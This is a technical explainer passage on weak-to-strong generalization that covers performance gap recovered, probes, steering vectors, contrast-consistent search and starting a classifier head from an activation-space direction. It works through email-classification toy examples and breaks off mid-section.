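# Steering vectors and probe directions as a starting point for training on weak labels

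## Weak labels, salience and directions in activation space

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable pretrained model, trained on labels from a less capable supervisor, to become more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named and measured it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people may one day have to train AI systems on tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a million lines of code are safe to run, and that many of the labels they supply will be wrong. These are weak labels, and the person or model producing them is the weak supervisor.

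A strong model (often called "the student") trained on weak labels could learn either the task or the supervisor's way of doing the task, including its mistakes. The labels favour the second, since the supervisor's habits account for all of them and the task accounts only for the correct ones. One proposal is to make the student more likely to learn the task by using a direction in its activation space. Researchers can often find a direction in a pretrained model that tracks a concept such as truth or sentiment. They could start training from that direction, or add it to the model's activations during training. How much this helps depends on how well the student already learns the task from weak labels alone.

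### The experiment

Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails into complaints and everything else. Using the method of Burns and colleagues, it first fine-tunes a small model, the weak supervisor, on emails with correct labels. This model might recognize "this is a disgrace" as a complaint but miss a sarcastic one like "thank you so much for the third broken kettle".

Next, the small model labels a fresh batch of emails. Burns and colleagues split each of their language datasets in half so that the small model would label examples it wasn't trained on, since its accuracy on its own training examples would be misleadingly high. Their weak labels on these tasks were soft, meaning they were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A soft label for an email might be a 0.8 probability that it is a complaint. The company then fine-tunes a large model on only the weakly labelled batch.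 Finally, it trains a second copy of the large model on true labels. The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do. The company tests all three models on the same emails and scores them against the true labels.

The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

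If the supervisor gets 70% of the test emails right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 80%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the strong model has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap and PGR is 50%. A PGR of zero means the strong model only matched the supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. Small changes in accuracy move PGR a lot when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 50 percentage points.

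Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, PGR was usually around 10%. An extra loss term that reinforced the strong model's confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

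Those figures are from 2023. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran the same kind of experiment with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of nine AI agents that invented their own methods reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47), but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure brought no statistically significant gain. These results show that a PGR close to 1 is reachable for one pair of small models, but not that the problem has a general solution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data distribution shifts,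 plain weak-label training often leaves the strong model worse than its supervisors.

### Beating the supervisor and copying it

A model trained to reproduce someone's answers can give better ones, and the reason is not obvious. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned most of what it needs in pretraining. A model that has read a large part of the internet has some representation of what a complaint is, including sarcastic complaints, and the weak labels only have to pick out that representation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70% accuracy, can reach 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models are right about different examples and training can combine what they know.

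Given unlimited weakly labelled data, a strong model flexible enough to express every quirk of its supervisor should learn to imitate it perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Real training runs stop well short of that. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes this precise for a simple linear regression, where training on a finite number *m* of weakly labelled examples confines the solution to an *m*-dimensional subspace, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly.

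Students do copy some of their supervisors' errors, though. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy on true labels rise early in training and then fall, sometimes before the model had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best point raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires the true labels. They also found that the strong model's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share some mistakes. Larger students shared fewer mistakes with their supervisors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to imitate.

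How much a student improves on its weak labels depends on the kind of errors they contain. In one synthetic test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce them completely, and it hardly improved on them. When they instead flipped labels at random to match the error rate, the student did far better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. They also tested an extreme case of easily imitated errors by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, against roughly 0.2 on the original tasks.

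Later theory gives this a cleaner form. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider squared error and a student that fits a linear layer on frozen features. Split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that those features can express and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that they cannot. Leaving aside sampling noise,

$$\text{supervisor's risk} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + A,$$

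where *A* is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so it wins exactly when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ exceeds *A*. Two sets of supervisors can have the same average squared error of 5 and yet leave the student with a risk of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar view by comparing the two models' representations: the harmful errors are those that fall where the strong model's representation overlaps with what the weak model's leaves out.

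But a student that can copy its supervisor's errors does not always do so. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct a case where the student could express its supervisor perfectly and the weak labels are, in the limit, hardly better than coin flips. The student still becomes accurate when it has enough of these labels, because the true direction stands out more strongly in its features than in the supervisor's. With too few labels, it does no better than chance.

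### Salience, and how one might see it

Burns and colleagues use "salience" to mean roughly how much a concept stands out to a model. They hypothesize that weak-to-strong training works when the intended concept is salient to the strong model, because weak labels are then enough to bring it out. They list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions. They also warn that "what a person would say here" may be highly salient to future models, which will be trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Weak labels from people could then bring out an imitation of people, including their errors.

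As a language model processes an email, each layer produces vectors of numbers called activations. Let *h* be the activation vector at the last word of an email. If complaints tend to lie further along some line through the space of these vectors than other emails do, the vector *w* pointing along that line is a direction for the concept of a complaint, and the product $w \cdot h$ measures how far along it a given email lies. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to such directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list a fair number of counterexamples in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

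A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, fitted to a model's activations while the model stays frozen. For the emails, it would compute $w \cdot h + b$ and output "complaint" when the result is positive, so its weights $w$ are a direction in activation space. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

Burns and colleagues used, as one possible measure of salience, how well a linear probe on the model's final activations does the task. On a subset of their language tasks, probes fitted with true labels averaged 72%, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with true labels, the probe scored 78%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct concept more linearly accessible, closing 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning.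 This is mixed evidence for supplying a direction in advance, because directions evidently matter to the outcome but ordinary training already improves them without that help.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for a two-layer network. Pretraining gives their strong model a low-dimensional subspace that contains the target direction, and the weak labels are enough to find that direction within it. The proof makes the strong assumption that inputs lie almost entirely in the right subspace.

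Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give pretraining a larger role in their explanation in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They ran weak-to-strong training from hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed and later ones succeeded, with a fairly abrupt change in between. Success correlated with how linearly the model represented concepts, but many other things also improve over pretraining, so the correlation can't show that linear structure is the cause.

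Their theory is more suggestive. Let *r* be the distance between the student's current direction and the true one. Close enough to the truth, the pull of training towards it is at least

$$\mu r^2 - \phi r,$$

where $\mu$ reflects the shape of the loss and $\phi$ bounds the bias that the supervisor introduces. The expression is positive only while *r* is larger than $\phi/\mu$. Inside that distance the guarantee runs out, and improvement levels off at a point that the supervisor's bias determines. A random start, meanwhile, is too far away for the pull to take hold at all. Their proof guarantees a workable region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the true direction, for three example activation functions, though in simulations it stretched to about 50 degrees.

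In this theory, pretraining supplies the good starting point. If the theory also holds for a starting point that a researcher chooses, a well-aimed direction could make a run succeed that would otherwise fail, but it would not by itself change the plateau. None of these results tests this, and a large pretrained model may already be in the region of good starting points on most tasks.

### Where a direction can enter

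A direction can be useful without being inserted into the model. Wen and colleagues' agents devised one method that finds a direction in the strong model's activations without any labels, then uses its agreement with the weak labels to decide which examples to weight more heavily in training. The method reached a PGR of 0.93, but it also included a gradient-free search over weights and an average over 16 runs, so it is unclear how much the direction contributed.

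Putting the direction into the model itself can happen at the classifier head. A language model normally ends in an unembedding layer, which turns the last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For classification, Burns and colleagues replaced it with a head: a linear layer with one output per class. With two classes only the difference between the two rows of weights matters, and the probability of "complaint" is

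$$\sigma\big((w_1 - w_0)\cdot h + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *b* is a constant offset. The head has to start somewhere. Burns and colleagues started theirs from the unembedding weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so even their baseline began from a direction of sorts, just not one chosen for the task. The proposal is to set $w_1 - w_0$ to the complaint direction instead. Before the first training step, the model then classifies emails as a probe along that direction would. After it, the weak labels start to change the head and, in full fine-tuning, every layer beneath it. Nothing holds the head in place. Theory offers limited help here: the result of Li and Cai covers a head that starts from zero, a different start adds an offset that needs separate treatment, and fine-tuning the whole network falls outside their assumptions.

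A steering vector *v* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations at a layer in the middle of the model to change its behaviour. This replaces the activation *h* with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector can be the weights of a probe or, more commonly, a difference between average activations. Researchers normally steer a finished model while it is in use, without changing its weights. Barez and colleagues describe steering as effective but brittle, since a direction found on one model, task or set of texts may fail on another. When researchers add the vector during training instead, the weights adapt to it.

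The reverse operation takes a direction away. Projecting *w* out of the activations means replacing *h* with

$$h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which leaves nothing of *h* along *w*. If the small model in the email example labels by angry wording, its labels invite the large model to do likewise. Projecting out an "anger" direction during training would make that shortcut harder to learn, provided that the direction captures anger and little else. Whichever way the activations change, the change is there at every training step, whereas a starting head exerts its influence once and then drifts. It also leaves a decision for the end of training that a head start never raises: whether to keep the intervention in the finished model or take it out, and with it whatever the weights had come to rely on.

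## How a starting direction is found

A direction used to start a classifier head, or added to a model's activations, usually comes from the difference between two class averages, a linear probe, one of two methods that need no labels, or the model's own output weights. For training on weak labels, the main question is where the direction's information comes from. A probe fitted to the weak labels uses the same labels that the model will train on anyway. A probe fitted to easy cases that people have checked, or a direction found without labels, adds information that the weak supervisor did not provide.

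For most of these sources, the researcher first runs the emails through the frozen strong model and records an activation vector *h* for each email, at one layer and usually at the last token.

### Class averages and probes

The simplest source is the difference of class means. Average the activations of the emails labelled as complaints to get $\mu_1$, average the rest to get $\mu_0$, and subtract:

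$$w_{\text{mean}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

This method needs no training, but the choice of comparison emails matters. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes comparison texts that express the opposite of the concept from texts that lack it. If each complaint is paired with an email that differs only in not being a complaint, the subtraction cancels whatever the two share, such as topic and length, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

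Random labelling errors do surprisingly little harm here. Suppose half the emails are complaints and the supervisor mislabels a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of each class. The emails labelled as complaints then average $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_1 + \varepsilon\mu_0$, the others average $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0 + \varepsilon\mu_1$, and the difference is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If a supervisor labels 70% of emails correctly and its errors are random, the vector has 40% of the length it would have with correct labels but, apart from sampling noise, still points in the right direction. But a supervisor that goes by angry wording puts angry emails that aren't complaints into the complaint average and polite complaints into the non-complaint average, so the vector tilts towards anger.

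A logistic probe takes some fitting. Its weights *w* and offset *b* minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b),$$

where $y_i$ is the label, which can be a soft one such as 0.8, and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. The penalty is especially useful when the labels are weak. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and when there are more dimensions than emails, some direction will usually reproduce any set of yes-or-no labels perfectly, mistakes included. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses a fairly strong penalty ($\lambda = 10$), after rescaling each activation coordinate to mean zero and variance one. Burns and colleagues used no penalty in their weak-to-strong probing experiments and instead chose when to stop by checking agreement with held-out weak labels.

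Probes fitted to weak labels can be more accurate than the labels. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak labels came from AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A probe on a newer frozen vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, which gives a PGR of about 42%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports more mixed results with text. Probes that classified individual tokens did better than the weaker model that labelled their training data, but probes that classified whole documents consistently did worse. Sorting emails is a document-level task, so a probe fitted to weak labels may be a poor starting point for it.

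The alternative is to fit the probe to trusted labels on easy examples and hope that the direction also works on harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a probe to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to maths problems, among other things. There is some reason to expect such transfer. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that probes fitted to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. The company in the email example could have its staff check a few hundred blatant complaints and hope that the resulting direction also covers the sarcastic ones.

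### Two directions from the same data

Class averages and probes can give quite different directions even when every label is correct. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first tracks how heated the wording is, which varies a lot among both complaints and other emails. The second tracks whether the writer wants something put right, which varies little within either group. Complaints average 2 units higher on the first coordinate and 1 unit higher on the second, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 0.25, so the within-class covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4,\, 0.25)$.

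To separate the classes well, a probe should rely less on a coordinate that is noisy within each class. The standard correction, Fisher's linear discriminant, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance:

$$w_{\text{probe}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.5,\ 4).$$

The cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{2\times 0.5 + 1\times 4}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{16.25}} \approx 0.555,$$

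so they are about 56 degrees apart. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed, the best cut-off along (2, 1) classifies 73% of emails correctly and the best cut-off along (0.5, 4) classifies 87%. Yet (2, 1) is the vector that takes the average ordinary email to the average complaint, and no multiple of (0.5, 4) does that.

A logistic probe heads for the corrected direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two coincide given unlimited data and classes that share a covariance matrix. With real models there are usually fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, get round this by adding a constant to its diagonal:

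$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one applies more of the correction. Sadeghi and Becker tried the whole range on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension. At that setting, a random held-out example with the concept outscored one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain mean difference. For steering, they found that directions nearer the mean difference work better. A head has to classify from its first step, which favours starting from the corrected direction.

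### Directions from unlabelled pairs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced it to find out what a model represents as true, regardless of what the model outputs. The input is a set of contrast pairs. For each email, the researcher writes the question "Is this email a complaint?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations, $\phi^+$ for "Yes" and $\phi^-$ for "No".

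The two versions differ in which of them is true, but also in whether they end in "Yes" or "No", and the second difference is the easier one to find. To remove it, Burns, Ye and colleagues normalize each group separately:

$$\tilde\phi^+_i = \phi^+_i - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi^-_i = \phi^-_i - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average over all the "Yes" versions and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" versions. They also rescale the activations, which matters less. A linear probe $p(\tilde\phi) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi + b)$ then gives each version a probability of being true. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two probabilities, the loss for one pair is

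$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.9, which is contradictory, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Giving both 0.5 is consistent but useless, and the confidence term adds 0.25 to the loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues minimize the average loss by gradient descent from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. The probe answers "Yes" when the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is above one half. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this condition simplifies to $\theta\cdot(\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^-) > 0$, so only the difference within each pair affects the answer.

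The confidence term turns out to do more than rule out the useless solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, dropped each term in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. With the confidence term alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone it fell to between 60% and 70%, and blocking the useless solution by other means did little to restore it, with accuracies between 58% and 77%. Their explanation is that a direction along which nothing varies much looks consistent for trivial reasons, and that the confidence term pushes the search towards directions with a lot of variation. They replace the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. One version amounts to finding the unit vector *w* that minimizes

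$$\sum_i (w\cdot\tilde\phi^+_i)(w\cdot\tilde\phi^-_i),$$

which is most negative when the two members of each pair lie far out on opposite sides. This removes the dependence on a random start, which can be large. Over 30 random starts on a Llama-2 model, CCS accuracy hardly varied on Amazon reviews but had a standard deviation of 16 points on one dataset of logical entailments.

Burns, Ye and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, which takes the first principal component of the differences within pairs. That is the unit vector *w* along which the differences vary most, the one that maximizes

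$$\sum_i \big(w\cdot(\tilde\phi^+_i - \tilde\phi^-_i)\big)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives $-2(w\cdot\tilde\phi^+_i)(w\cdot\tilde\phi^-_i)$, which rewards directions that give the two members of a pair opposite signs, plus two squared terms that reward any variation. A direction along which the activations vary a lot for irrelevant reasons can therefore score highest. Schouten and Bloem probably saw this when they used the activations at the full stop ending each text. On statements about which country a city is in, the first component was 51% accurate and the second 97%.

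Neither method's objective is defined in terms of truth or complaints. Any property that flips within each pair can satisfy it, and later work showed CCS finding other such properties instead of truth.

### The weights of two answer words

The last source, the model's unembedding weights, needs no data. A model's log-odds of "Yes" over "No" as the next token are $(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$, where $h$ is its final activation and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the unembedding weights for the two words. A head that starts from $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$ therefore begins with the answer the model would give if it were asked the question and limited to those two words.

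How good this start is depends on whether the input includes the question. If the model is prompted to answer 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, a head that starts from the "0" and "1" weights, as in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, starts from the model's own guess. Without such a prompt, the two digits have no connection to complaints. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues started a single-output head from the weights of an arbitrary token unrelated to the task. Models also tend to favour one answer word regardless of the question. Burns, Ye and colleagues corrected for this by moving the threshold until the answers split evenly, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

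### How accurate the unsupervised directions were

The original CCS experiments, from 2022, used models that are now old and small: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news topics, entailment, story endings, yes-or-no questions and common sense, with up to 1,000 examples each and about nine phrasings of every question. The averages leave out T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. The table shows them alongside results from Fry and colleagues, who compared several objectives on five datasets with UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo.

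| Source of the answers | Burns, Ye and colleagues | Fry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | – | 63.9% |
| Asking the model, with the threshold corrected | 67.2% | – |
| CCS | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| First principal component of pair differences | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement loss | – | 75.6% |
| Probe fitted to true labels | 83.7% | 86.7% |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than asking the model and more than 12 points less accurate than a probe trained on true labels. The gain over asking varied by model. CCS was almost 13 points ahead on T5 but 2 points behind on RoBERTa. It was also less sensitive to how the question was phrased. When Burns, Ye and colleagues put absurd question-and-answer pairs before each question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar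 effect, though, so the model may have been reacting more to the odd format than to the falsehoods.

In one test, CCS often did well with a handful of unlabelled pairs and sometimes with a single one, although results varied widely between datasets. The test used the phrasing on which each model's own answers were most accurate, and finding that phrasing requires labels. Even so, the result suggests that such a direction can be found with little data compared with the training run it would start.

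Fry and colleagues' midpoint-displacement loss rewards distance between the members of a pair and penalizes pairs whose midpoint lies far from zero. They used true labels to choose the setting that balances the two, so the 75.6% accuracy isn't a fully unsupervised result. A random direction got 64%, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from carefully built pairs rather than from optimization. Fry and colleagues likewise conclude that CCS succeeds more because of its paired data than because of its particular loss. Methods with similar accuracy can still find different directions, and so could start a head from quite different places. The average cosine was 0.17 between CCS and the first principal component, 0.36 between CCS and the probe trained with true labels, and only 0.78 between different runs of CCS.

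### From a direction to a head

Since only the difference between a two-class head's rows of weights matters, a researcher can start the head from a direction *w* by setting

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,c\,w, \qquad w_0 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,c\,w,$$

which gives

$$P(\text{complaint}) = \sigma(s\,c\,w\cdot h + b).$$

Here *s* is +1 or −1 and sets the sign, *c* is a positive number that sets the scale, and *h* must come from the layer that the head takes as input. If the researcher found *w* on activations with their mean *m* subtracted, but the head takes raw activations, the researcher must also subtract $s\,c\,w\cdot m$ from the offset *b*. A CCS direction comes from texts with an answer attached, so the simplest approach is to train the head on emails followed by the question and "Yes", with $\mu^+$ as the mean, so that it predicts whether that answer is true.

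**Sign.** Labelled data determine a direction's sign, meaning which side stands for true, and so does the choice of answer words. CCS and principal components do not. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and *b* turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*, and the CCS loss stays the same as long as each pair's probabilities add up to one. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both signs and reported the better result, and Canavan and colleagues also chose the sign that scored best. That is reasonable for measuring what a direction contains, but someone training a model has no true labels for choosing the sign. Burns, Ye and colleagues describe how it could in principle be found without them. If two statements get opposite answers, the claim that both are true must be false, so the side that claim falls on is the false side.

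Weak labels offer an easier way. If the direction is right with probability *a*, the supervisor is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, the agreement rate is 62%, against 38% for the reversed direction, and a few hundred emails are enough to tell the two apart. This only requires that the supervisor and the direction both beat chance. High agreement doesn't establish that the direction is about complaints, since a direction for anger would agree well with a supervisor that relies on anger.

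**Scale.** Multiplying *w* by ten leaves the predicted classes unchanged (given a matching offset) but makes the model far more confident. In the two-coordinate example, a head that used (2, 1) unscaled would be 92% confident at each class average, although only 73% of its answers would be right. The best multiplier there is about 0.31. A principal component has length one by convention, so its length doesn't indicate how confident the head should be. One can instead hold the direction fixed and fit only *c* and *b* to the weak labels. Fitting just two numbers leaves little room to learn the supervisor's mistakes, though noise in the labels will make the fitted scale somewhat too small.

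The scale of the starting head also influences how far fine-tuning moves the features beneath it, as Tomihari and Sato (2024) show in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. No standard length for steering vectors suits every model. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a vector just large enough to move the LLaMA model noticeably would be tiny compared with the ordinary variation in Gemma.

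The best direction is often in a middle layer, but the head takes its input from the last layer. With T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns, Ye and colleagues got better CCS results from middle layers than from the last one. The vectors at both layers may have the same length, but the layers in between transform them, so a middle-layer direction copied into the head is applied to a different representation from the one it was found in. Answer-word weights avoid this problem because they already belong to the last layer.

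A linear approximation can carry a direction across. Fit a map that predicts middle-layer activations from last-layer ones, $h_{\text{mid}} \approx M h_{\text{last}} + a$. Then

$$w\cdot h_{\text{mid}} \approx (M^\top w)\cdot h_{\text{last}} + w\cdot a,$$

so the head should start from $M^\top w$. Sadeghi and Becker used this rule to move probes between different models, where the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. They did not try it between layers of one model. It is simpler to find the direction at the last layer in the first place and accept some loss of accuracy, or to add the middle-layer direction as a steering vector at the layer it came from.

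True labels can also enter unnoticed through the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on an unmodified set of maths problems, which they needed the answers to identify. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, a little under halfway through each model. When they later tried ten depths, the detection score at that layer was on average within 0.004 of the best, so fixing the layer in advance may lower the score very little.

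## What training does with a classifier head that starts from a direction

Whether a starting direction has a lasting effect depends partly on which parts of the model are trained. If only the head is trained, the starting direction usually has no lasting effect.

### Training the head alone

Keep the strong model frozen and fit the head to the weak labels, using the logistic loss with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights. This loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate dips where gradient descent could get stuck. The penalty also guarantees a single lowest point. Two runs on the same labels that start from different heads $w_0$ and $w_0'$ therefore close in on each other. Leaving the offset aside, after *k* steps with a small enough learning rate $\eta$,

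$$\|w_k - w_k'\| \le (1-2\eta\lambda)^k\,\|w_0 - w_0'\|.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the distance between the two heads at least halves every 350 steps, and after 3,500 steps less than a thousandth of it is left. A head that starts from the complaint direction converges to the same weights as one that starts from zero or from a direction for anger. With squared error, probing is standard linear regression, as *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) notes, and one can solve a linear regression without a starting point.

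The start can matter if training stops early. It can also matter if there is no penalty and there are fewer emails than dimensions. Without a penalty, each step changes the head by a weighted sum of the training activations,

$$\eta\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i,$$

so any part of the starting head that is perpendicular to all of those activations stays as it was. With 1,000 emails and 5,000 dimensions, that leaves at least 4,000 dimensions untouched. This part of the head has no effect on the training emails but can affect new ones. The weak-to-strong probes of Burns and colleagues had no penalty and stopped early, so a different start might have changed their results.

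The same sum describes the first step of a head that starts from zero, where every $p_i$ is one half. If the labels are yes-or-no and split evenly, that step moves the head to a multiple of the difference between the weak labels' class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. Starting from that difference therefore saves only about one training step.

### When a shortcut competes with the truth

A small example shows what a classifier head learns from weak labels and how long one that starts from a good direction can stay near it. Let *t* be +1 if an email is a complaint and −1 if it isn't, and let *s* be +1 if the wording is angry and −1 if it is calm. Half the emails are complaints, half are angry, and the two are independent. The supervisor's label is right 95% of the time when wording and content agree, as in an angry complaint, and 60% of the time when they conflict, as in a calm complaint. Overall,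 77.5% of the labels are correct.

The student's probability of "complaint" is $\sigma(a t + b s)$. With plenty of data and no penalty, the best weights reproduce the log-odds of the labels in both situations:

$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41,$$

which gives $a \approx 1.67$ and $b \approx 1.27$. The student has put a lot of weight on anger, but since *a* is larger than *b*, its answer follows *t* every time. It is 100% accurate after training on labels that are 77.5% accurate.

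Now suppose the supervisor is right in only 40% of the conflicting cases. Label accuracy drops by 10 points, to 67.5%. The two weights swap, so the student's answer always follows *s* and its accuracy falls to 50%. A penalty shrinks both weights without changing which is larger. If *t* and *s* are the student's only features, training the lower layers doesn't change the result either, because any model that fits these log-odds gives the same answers.

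The starting direction appears nowhere in this calculation. It affects only the path. The gap $d = a - b$ decides which feature the student follows when the two conflict, and each step of gradient descent changes it by

$$\eta\,\big(q - \sigma(d)\big),$$

where *q* is the share of conflicting cases in which the label follows *t*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's accuracy goes as follows:

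| Starting head | Labels right in 60% of conflicts | Labels right in 40% of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 (truth) | 100% throughout | 100% for about 75 steps, then 50% |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 100% from the first step | 50% from the first step |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 2 (anger) | 50% for about 75 steps, then 100% | 50% throughout |

With the better labels, the good start is no more accurate than starting from zero, and the bad start only causes a delay. With the worse labels, the good start helps, but only for about 75 steps, or about 110 if the starting vector is twice as long.

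Stopping within those 75 steps would give a perfect classifier. But as the student switches from *t* to *s*, its agreement with the weak labels rises from 67.5% to 77.5%. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, as Burns and colleagues did for their probes, would therefore select the student after the switch, which is right half the time.

The starting point can have a lasting effect when the training emails contain no conflicts. If every complaint is angry and every other email is calm, the loss depends only on $a + b$, and without a penalty *d* never changes from its starting value. A head that starts on the complaint direction then still classifies polite complaints correctly when they turn up later. A direction is therefore most likely to make a permanent difference where the weak labels fit the intended concept and the shortcut equally well, and least likely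 to where the supervisor's labels systematically favor the shortcut.

### When the features train too

In full fine-tuning, the head also influences how the rest of the network changes. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse this with a two-layer linear model,

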